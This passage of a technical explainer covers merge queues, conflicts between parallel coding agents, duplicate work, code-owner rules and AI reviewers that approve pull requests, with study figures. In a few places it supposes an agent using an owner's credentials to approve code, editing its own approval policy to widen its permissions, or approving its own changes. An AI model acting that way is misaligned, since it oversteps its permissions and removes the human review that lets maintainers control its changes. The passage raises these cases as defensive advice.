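When the queue splits a batch, it should test the second half on top of whatever it has accepted from the first. Suppose the rename is in the first half and the arrivals page is in the second. If the queue tests each half separately on the old main, both pass, even though they fail together.

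GitHub's queue doesn't offer this kind of batching. It has a setting for how many pull requests to merge at once, but according to its manual, this doesn't combine their CI runs. *State of Merge Queues* (Danjou, 2026) lists automatic splitting and separate queues for different parts of a repository as the main features GitHub's queue lacks. Danjou runs Mergify, which sells a queue with both. Even among Mergify's customers, 94% of merges in private repositories go through one at a time.

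In Mergify's data on about 153,000 merges, 5.1% of those in private repositories had been part of a batch that failed, compared with 1.1% in open-source ones. These figures count every change in a failed batch, including the good ones, so Danjou overstates the problem by describing the 5.1% as one merge in 20 that "would have broken main". The failed private batches held 5.8 pull requests on average, so if each contained one faulty change, only about 0.9% of the changes in private repositories were faulty. Flaky tests may also have caused some of the failures.

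The rate rose with team size, from 0.77% for teams of two to five developers to 12.5% for teams of more than 40. Larger teams have more changes in progress at once, but they may also use larger batches, in which one fault counts against more pull requests. A small team like the booking project's can probably use the strict setting until the waiting becomes annoying.

### From bors to SubmitQueue

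Merge queues are older than coding agents. Graydon Hoare, the designer of the Rust programming language, stated the principle behind them in his post *Not Rocket Science Rule*: "automatically maintain a repository of code that always passes all the tests". According to Huon (2015), Hoare wrote a program called bors in about 2013 to apply the rule, and a newer program, Homu, later replaced it. Jane Street's *Making never break the build scale* describes a simple version, in which a bot combines each request with the latest code before testing it.

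Testing one request at a time is too slow for a very large company. *Keeping master green at scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) describes Uber's SubmitQueue, which could handle thousands of commits a day while ensuring that every version of the main branch passed all its build steps.

SubmitQueue considers more possible outcomes than GitHub's queue does. If changes A and B are waiting ahead of C, then C might end up on main with both, either or neither of them. Covering every possibility takes one build for A, two for B and four for C, or 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 builds for n changes. With 20 changes, that is more than a million builds. SubmitQueue therefore predicts which outcomes are likely and builds those first. *CI at Scale* (2025) explains that SubmitQueue also identifies which changes are independent of each other so that it can build them separately. If C is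 independent of A and B, it needs only one build.

This analysis requires a build system that records which parts of the code depend on which others. *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (2025) warns that adopting Uber's approach may require a company to overhaul its CI completely. GitHub's merge queue and GitLab's equivalent, the merge train, test a fixed number of waiting changes in parallel and are much easier to set up. In May 2026, a user on Atlassian's forum reported already using Bitbucket's new merge queues.

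GitHub also relies on its own merge queue. By 2023, it had moved its large main repository and all its production services to the queue, which GitHub (2024) called the company's single entry point for code changes.

### When GitHub's queue removed merged code

On 23 April 2026, a bug in GitHub's merge queue caused some merges to undo earlier ones. It affected squash merges when the queue merged more than one pull request in a group. If the date fix and the arrivals page had been in the same group, merging the page could have removed the date fix from main.

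GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. The original commits still existed in Git, but the main branches were wrong, and GitHub couldn't safely repair all of them automatically. The Stack's *GitHub bug messed up customer code, COO plays down incident* reported that teams had to work out what was missing and restore it by hand.

According to GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), the faulty merges began at 16:05 UTC, but the company didn't post its first notice until 19:50. Required checks are a weak defence against such faults, because a merge that removes a fix can also remove its test, and the remaining tests still pass. A project could instead compare each new commit on main with the diff of its pull request. This would immediately show, for example, that a commit for the arrivals page had also changed the date parser.

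A queue also makes merging depend on one service. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* cited a third-party tracker's figure of 86% for GitHub's reliability that month. If the queue is the only way to get code into main, the project needs a procedure for urgent fixes during an outage.

### Why many agents at once make this harder

Any two open changes might conflict, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of changes. Twenty open changes make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and 40 make 780. If 0.5% of pairs conflict, the team can expect about one conflict with 20 open changes and about four with 40.

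Agents often work in parallel. Xu and colleagues analysed the same collection of pull requests as Ehsani and colleagues, covering December 2024 to July 2025. They found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another pull request from an agent in the same repository. Nearly all the overlapping pairs came from the same kind of agent, such as two sessions of Codex.

The researchers then took one overlapping pair from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two changes with Git. They could test 716 pairs:

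| Pair | Textual conflicts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 119 of 601 | 19.8% |
| Different agents | 48 of 115 | 41.7% |

Source code made up 84.4% of the conflicting files, and lock files and other dependency lists made up only 3.9%. About 42% of the conflicts involved whole files rather than individual lines. Either one agent had edited a file that the other deleted, or both had created the same file with different contents.

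The study didn't build or test the merged code, so it missed every semantic conflict. But some of the textual conflicts it counted wouldn't have mattered in practice. If someone gives two agents the same task to choose the better result, their patches will probably conflict, but nobody intends to merge both. This could explain part of the high conflict rate between different agents.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested 107,026 unmerged pull requests from agents and found that 27.67% had conflicts with main. It tested the open ones against the current main, so long-neglected ones had plenty of time to develop a conflict. If the same rate holds for the unmerged pull requests it couldn't test, about 4% of the full collection of 932,791 ended up with an unresolved conflict.

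Smaller changes had fewer conflicts. In the group of pull requests with a median of two changed lines, 9.9% had conflicts, compared with nearly 30% in the group with a median of 25. Reducing over-editing should therefore reduce conflicts, although part of the difference may be because larger tasks take longer.

There is less evidence on semantic conflicts. In Mergify's data, 1.9% of pull requests written with AI assistance had been in a failed batch, compared with 4.4% of the rest. The AI-assisted rate was also lower among changes of similar size, and in 21 of the 27 repositories where the rates differed. But people working with an assistant wrote most of the AI-assisted changes. Agents working alone produced only a few hundred of the 153,000 merges, so the figures don't show what happens when a hundred agents work on one repository.

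The developer Mitchell Hashimoto argues that merge queues become untenable if agents produce 100 or 1,000 times as many changes. In response, Danjou (2026) agrees in *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. AI Agents Need More* that putting all changes through a single queue, one at a time, would be too slow. He recommends batching changes and using separate queues for independent parts of the code.

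The earlier arithmetic supports the concern. At a 5% failure rate and with 10-minute checks, a queue like GitHub's can merge at most about 19 changes per round, or 114 an hour. Separate queues raise the total only if the parts of the code they cover are independent. If the booking form and the arrivals page both use `parseDate`, renaming it affects both, and their queues have to wait for each other.

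A team can also avoid some conflicts by making risky changes in stages. The developer could have added `parseBookingDate` and kept `parseDate` as a second name for the same function. The arrivals page would then have worked whichever change merged first. Once no branch uses the old name, the team can delete it in a later pull request.

### Duplicate work

Agents without information about each other's work can also solve the same problem twice. Of the rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues sampled, 142 were duplicates and two targeted the wrong branch. Duplicates made up 43% of the rejected pull requests that had been properly reviewed. A team that wants to reduce rejections should therefore worry more about duplicate tasks than about wrong target branches.

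Tests don't detect duplicates, since both versions may be correct. It is cheaper to look for existing work before the agent starts, and the booking project's branch names make this easy:

```
git ls-remote --heads origin "agent/142-*"
```

If the command lists a branch, someone has probably already given issue 142 to an agent. The command finds only branches that follow the naming rule, so the agent should also search open pull requests for the issue number. Two agents that start at the same moment could still fail to detect each other. To prevent that, the system that assigns tasks should mark the issue as taken before it starts an agent.

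## Who may approve a change and how strict gates should be

A change can pass every check on an up-to-date branch and still be a bad idea, so many projects also require someone to approve it. On GitHub, a reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes or only leave comments, and an administrator sets how many approvals a merge into main needs. AI reviewers can now approve changes too, so a project that wants a person to read each change has to require that in its rules.

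### Approvals and code owners

GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number of approvals, according to Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a guide to using Claude as a reviewer. If the booking project requires one approval and a bot supplies it, the date fix could reach main before a person has looked at it.

The guide recommends requiring approval from code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular files. A project lists them in a file called CODEOWNERS:

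```
# If several lines match a file, the last one applies
*                  @bookings/developers
/src/payments/     @bookings/payments
/.github/          @bookings/maintainers
```

Any member of the developers' team can approve the fix to `src/dates.ts`, but a change to the payment code needs approval from someone on the payments team. The first line assigns an owner to every file the other lines don't cover. Without it, the date fix wouldn't need a code owner's approval.

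Requiring a code owner's approval guarantees that a person approves the change only if all the owners are people. Anthropic also recommends dismissing approvals when someone pushes new commits. Suppose a developer approves the date fix at 10:00 and the agent pushes a rewrite of the email function at 10:05. If the approval still counts, the rewrite can reach main without anyone reading it. The guide also says to keep agents away from code owners' credentials, because an agent logged in as an owner could approve changes in that person's name.

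Its last condition is to turn off bypass so that the rules also apply to administrators. A small team may still want an exemption for urgent repairs when the only other reviewer is asleep. The "For pull requests only" exemption is best for this because a colleague can read the pull request the next morning.

GitHub's rulesets can now let only chosen users, teams or apps dismiss a review that blocks a merge, according to the newsletter Main Branch.

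### Why the person who assigned the task can't approve it

If a developer asks Copilot to fix an issue, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval of the resulting pull request towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it.

GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests. But Copilot opens pull requests from its own account, so without a special rule, the developer who prompted it would count as an independent reviewer. That developer could then choose the task, steer the agent and approve the result, even if the project requires a second person's judgement.

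The booking project's own agent doesn't get this protection because it runs under a service account, and GitHub has no record of who assigned the task. The team could have the developer who assigned it open the pull request after the agent pushes its branch. GitHub would then treat that developer as the author and require someone else's approval.

Independent approval takes a lot of time when agents open many pull requests. If five developers each give Copilot six tasks a day, 30 pull requests need a reviewer who didn't ask for them. At 15 minutes each, that is seven and a half hours of reviewing a day, or an hour and a half per developer. A developer who works alone has no independent reviewer, and so must either require no approvals or use an exemption.

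### How often people review agents' changes

Most agents' pull requests in open-source projects show no sign of a human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the same 33,596 pull requests as Ehsani and colleagues. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests in repositories that had both:

| | Agents, all repositories | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
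|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The 61.4% covers pull requests with no recorded review of any kind. Including those reviewed only by AI, 84% had no recorded human review. The true share without human review is probably lower, because the researchers counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer had read and silently approved it.

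In the shared repositories, people took part in reviews of agents' work about as often as in reviews of colleagues' work. The low overall rate of human review therefore seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code, and many projects hardly review anything in writing.

But about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as "fix the lint failure", compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Excluding these and commands to other automated tools, agents' pull requests received 0.43 human comments on average and people's received 0.74. These counts still include remarks such as "looks good to me", so they are weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the code. The researchers also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

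Human review of AI-written code may take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests. They said they paid more attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent. These survey answers are self-reported and may differ from how respondents review in practice.

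### Why maintainers reject agents' changes

A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that a review caught a fault. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. Two people classified each one from its comments, test results and history:

| Reason for rejection | Pull requests | Share |
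|---|---|---|
| The agent's work failed, for example in tests or a reviewer's opinion | 126 | 35.7% |
| The workflow, such as a duplicate, an inactive request or a trial run | 110 | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

Agents' faulty work accounts for 53% of the explained rejections, and for between 36% and 69% of all rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones it caused. The researchers conclude that rejection rates greatly overstate agents' errors. This is true of the duplicates but uncertain for the third of rejections that nobody explained.

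They also inspected 364 merged pull requests. In 28 of them, the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 28, a reviewer added commits (15.4% in total). In 79.1%, neither was visible, and the rest were unclear.

Copilot and Devin accounted for 54 of the 56 cases with visible human involvement, while Codex had one in 167. The difference may reflect the projects that use each agent as much as the quality of the code. When reviewers stepped in, they commonly dealt with missing tests, CI settings or project conventions, and less often with the core of the change. Required checks could catch some of these problems before a person reviews the pull request.

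### Cloudflare's AI reviewers

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, lets AI reviewers both approve and block changes. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a CI job that starts when an engineer opens a merge request on GitLab. It launches up to seven specialised reviewers, which cover areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, checks doubtful ones against the source code and decides what to do:

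| What the coordinator concludes | Effect on GitLab |
|---|---|
| No problems, or only suggestions | Approval |
| Some warnings, but no risk to the live service | Approval with comments |
| Several warnings that form a pattern of risk | Any earlier approval by the system is withdrawn |
| A critical problem or a risk to the live service | The merge is blocked |

The system favours approval by design, so a single warning doesn't block an otherwise clean change. The reviewers' instructions also list what to ignore, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, because engineers soon stop reading comments from a tool that raises too many false alarms.

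The size of the review depends on how many lines change and which files they are in. A change of up to ten lines gets the coordinator and one general reviewer, at an average cost of $0.20. Larger changes get more reviewers, and any change to security-related files gets the full set, which costs $1.68 on average. The four-line date fix would therefore get the smallest review, but a four-line change to the login code would get the largest.

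Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Reviews cost an average of $1.19 each, or about $3.25 per merge request, since most requests went through several reviews. They produced about 1.2 findings per review.

Cloudflare says its security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%. But its own table gives the code quality reviewer 6,460 critical findings out of 74,898, or 8.6%, so the critical findings didn't come mainly from the security reviewer. The reviewers assigned these severity ratings themselves, and Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings were correct or how many bugs the system missed.

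A human reviewer can force an approval by commenting "break glass". People did this 288 times, in 0.6% of merge requests. The low rate Cloudflare is proud of is a share of all merge requests, including those the system never blocked. If the system blocked 5% of all merge requests, or about 2,400, people would have overridden roughly 12% of the blocks. An engineer can also reply that they won't fix a finding, and the system then treats it as resolved. The count of forced approvals doesn't include these disagreements.

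Cloudflare doesn't consider the system a replacement for human review. Its AI reviewers often lack information about the reasons behind a design, struggle with faults that depend on timing, and can't confirm that every program affected by a change still works. In the booking project, they could detect that the service now returns dates in a new format, but not whether a hotel's own software can read it.

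### Copilot's approvals and Claude Ship

GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, assesses in every review whether the pull request is ready. By default this assessment is only advice, but a project can let Copilot's approvals count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). GitHub dismisses these approvals when someone pushes new commits, as it does with human approvals.

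A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot can automatically review pull requests from bots, including its own cloud agent. A project that uses both features should check whether Copilot can approve a change that Copilot wrote. If it can, barring the person who assigned the task from approving the change no longer guarantees that another person looks at the code.

Anthropic launched Claude Ship in November 2026 for repositories on GitHub. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes its three parts:

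- **Code Review** looks for faults and posts its findings on the pull request.
- **PR Steward** repairs failed checks, merge conflicts and problems that reviewers have raised. After each push, it posts a comment on what it changed and how to undo it.
- **Claude Approvals** applies a policy that the team keeps in the repository. It can approve routine changes and send others to a person.

Code Review's findings don't approve or block a pull request, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*. A team can use them to block merges by writing a required check that fails if there are any serious findings. PR Steward can't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals can approve pull requests, and a team can set its branch rules to require that approval for every merge. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run Claude Approvals in observe-only mode.

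GitHub can merge a pull request automatically as soon as it meets every condition. If a team combines this with Claude Approvals and a permissive policy, a change can reach main without a person touching it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* announced automatic repairs and merging in Claude Code's desktop app too. Automatic merging leaves the requirements unchanged, but it removes a person's chance to notice before the merge that they are too weak.

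Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests between June and September, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%. Suppose the team had merged 1,000 pull requests and reverted 5% of them, or 50. If it then merged 2,000 and reverted 3%, it would have 60 reverts. Each change would be less likely to be reverted, but the team would have 10 more reverts to handle. Claude's review was one part of the team's process, and the models also improved during that period, so the figures don't show how much the AI reviewer contributed. Anthropic also warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

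### The dispute over strictness

One side of the dispute wants fewer changes to wait for a person's approval. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* argues that many companies have kept old approval gates and handoffs that stall the productivity gains from coding agents. When it launched Claude Ship, Anthropic said that approving every change is easy to keep up with "when people write every line", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. Anthropic sells both the agents that write the code and the tools that approve it, so it benefits if companies agree.

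The argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If agents open 30 pull requests a day and the team can read 20, the backlog reaches 200 after 20 working days. The waiting branches fall behind main and develop conflicts. Reviewers may start approving changes after a glance, which would leave the project with the delay of a strict gate but without the careful reading. Fixing mistakes after the merge looks better if they are rare and agents can repair them quickly.

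Supporters of stricter gates point out that repairing the code doesn't undo everything it did. Suppose a faulty date fix runs for one afternoon and 60 customers get rooms on the wrong days. Reverting the commit takes a minute, but somebody still has to find those customers and rebook them. A payment fault could charge people twice, and a leak of customers' data can't be reversed. Until someone reverts the commit, other agents also start new work from the faulty main branch.

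The practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* wanted credible evidence that the code works and a person who is clearly accountable for it. Anthropic similarly says in its guide to code review that separation of duties, meaning nobody can both make a change and let it through, holds only if the branch rules require a person's approval. That requirement is hard to reconcile with promoting automatic approval, unless a team limits automatic approval to changes for which it doesn't need separation of duties.

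How strict the gates should be depends largely on how often merged changes turn out to be faulty, how many of those faults a reviewer would catch, and how much harm the faults do. Two studies provide evidence on the first of these.

### Fixes after the merge

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that repaired earlier ones. Their data came from the same collection as Duma and colleagues' and covered projects with at least 500 stars. A later pull request was a candidate fix if it:

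1. merged in the same repository within 30 days,
2. had the label "fix" in the dataset, and
3. changed at least one of the same files, ignoring files such as lock files that change all the time.

A later fix to the same file is weak evidence that the earlier change caused the problem, since a busy file may receive several unrelated fixes in a month. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each candidate fix repaired something the earlier change had introduced. One researcher checked 60 of the fixes the model had confirmed and found that the model was right about 54.

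Of 4,505 agents' pull requests with a full 30 days of data, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. A team that measures quality by counting later fixes to the same files would therefore greatly exaggerate the problem. To compare agents with people, the researchers used only the period for which they had data on both:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
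| Candidate fix within 30 days | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |

Within the same repositories, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), a difference of about 13 fixes per 1,000 merges. Nearly all the agents' fixes in this comparison concern Codex and Devin, because the shared period ended in June 2025 and left little data on other agents. The researchers also didn't match the changes by difficulty.

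The same agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes, and people opened 27.4%. This supports the idea that agents can fix their own faults, but the figures don't show who noticed each fault, how much harm it did first, or how many faults nobody fixed. The paper cites another study in which automatic analysis found that 22.7% of the code problems introduced by agents were still present in the latest version.

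The results on review give less support to strict gates. Across all projects, changes that needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review. When the researchers compared changes within the same repository and controlled for the number of files, review time made no significant difference. Pull requests with more review comments and other review activity were more likely to need a fix later, as were those with more commits. Pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

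Difficult changes probably attract more comments, need more commits and contain more faults, so this pattern doesn't mean that reviews cause bugs. A project can still use it as a warning. An agent's pull request that has gone through many rounds of repairs deserves another careful look, even if all its checks now pass.

### Commits that introduced bugs

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) searched Python projects for commits with words such as "bug" or "fix" in their messages, then used a method called SZZ to find the earlier commits that had introduced the repaired code. They applied this to 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and 2,275 from people, matched by repository and period.

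They divided each project's use of agents into four equal periods. In all four, a smaller share of agents' pull requests contained a commit that SZZ identified as the source of a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period (p = 0.021), when it was still negligible.

SZZ makes a lot of mistakes. In an earlier evaluation that the researchers cite, the version they used found 67% of the commits that had really introduced bugs, but only 39% of the commits it blamed were guilty. Random errors of this kind make two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 10% of people's pull requests and 16% of agents' introduce a bug. At that accuracy, SZZ would blame

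0.67 × 10% + 0.116 × 90% ≈ 17.2%

of people's pull requests, where 0.116 is the share of innocent ones it has to blame for 39% of its accusations to be right. For agents, the figure would be

0.67 × 16% + 0.116 × 84% ≈ 20.5%.

Agents' changes would be 1.6 times as likely to contain a bug, but SZZ would blame them only 1.2 times as often.

The lower rate among agents in every period is more likely due to the choice of tasks than to random errors, which can shrink a difference but don't normally reverse it. Agents worked most often on documentation, outside packages and tests, and a spelling correction in a manual is unlikely to break the program. The researchers matched the pull requests by project and date but not by task.

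Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' result deserves more weight on how often changes need repairs, since about 90% of their confirmed fixes were real. Both studies describe agents from 2025, and current models may do better. More importantly, both compare code by different authors and don't test how strict gates should be. Settling that question would require randomly assigning similar changes to strict or loose rules and counting the faults that followed.

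### Matching approval to the risk

The measured rates still allow a rough estimate of how much review time it takes to prevent one later fix. Suppose a person spends 15 minutes on each of 1,000 agent-written changes, or 250 hours in total. If 3.68% of the changes contain a fault that would need a later fix, and the reviewer catches half of these faults, the reviews prevent about 18 fixes, with nearly 14 hours of reading for each.

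More generally, a review pays for itself if the average fault costs more than

c / (p × s),

where c is the cost of one review, p is the share of changes with a fault and s is the share of faults that the reviewer catches. The threshold is sensitive to all three:

| Time per review | Changes with a fault | Faults caught | A fault must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.68% | 50% | 13.6 hours |
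| 5 minutes | 3.68% | 50% | 4.5 hours |
| 15 minutes | 10% | 50% | 5 hours |

The first row probably understates the value of reviews. The 3.68% leaves out faults that nobody fixed within 30 days or that earlier reviews had already caught. Reviewers also reject duplicates and unwanted features. Even so, the estimate suggests that a typo in the booking project's manual doesn't justify a 15-minute review, while a fault that charges customers twice easily does. Requiring the same approval for both either wastes time on the manual or leaves the payment code underprotected.

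The team could let an AI reviewer approve documentation and keep a person's approval for everything else. It would require one approval in general and a code owner's approval for files that have an owner, then remove the owner from the documentation folder:

```
*                  @bookings/developers
/src/payments/     @bookings/payments
/.github/          @bookings/maintainers
# No owner, so any approval that counts is enough
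/docs/
```

A bot's approval would then be enough to merge a corrected manual page, but not the date fix. The team could write the same distinction into the policy for Claude Approvals, but a model has to interpret that policy, while GitHub enforces the CODEOWNERS rule by file path. The CODEOWNERS rule is therefore better for changes that must always have a person's approval. The policy file should also have a human owner, because an agent that could change it without human review could widen its own permissions.

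Before relying on automatic approval, the team can use observe-only mode to compare the AI reviewer's decisions with its own. Suppose the AI reviewer would have approved 200 documentation changes, and people who read them without knowing its verdict found no serious fault in any. The true share of bad approvals could still be 1.5%, because a run of 200 good ones would then happen by luck with probability

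0.985<sup>200</sup> ≈ 5%.

To rule out a bad-approval rate of 0.5% with the same confidence, the team would need about 600 changes without a bad approval. A sample of 200 may be plenty for documentation, but even a 0.5% rate could be too high for payment code, and a small team might need years to collect 600 changes.
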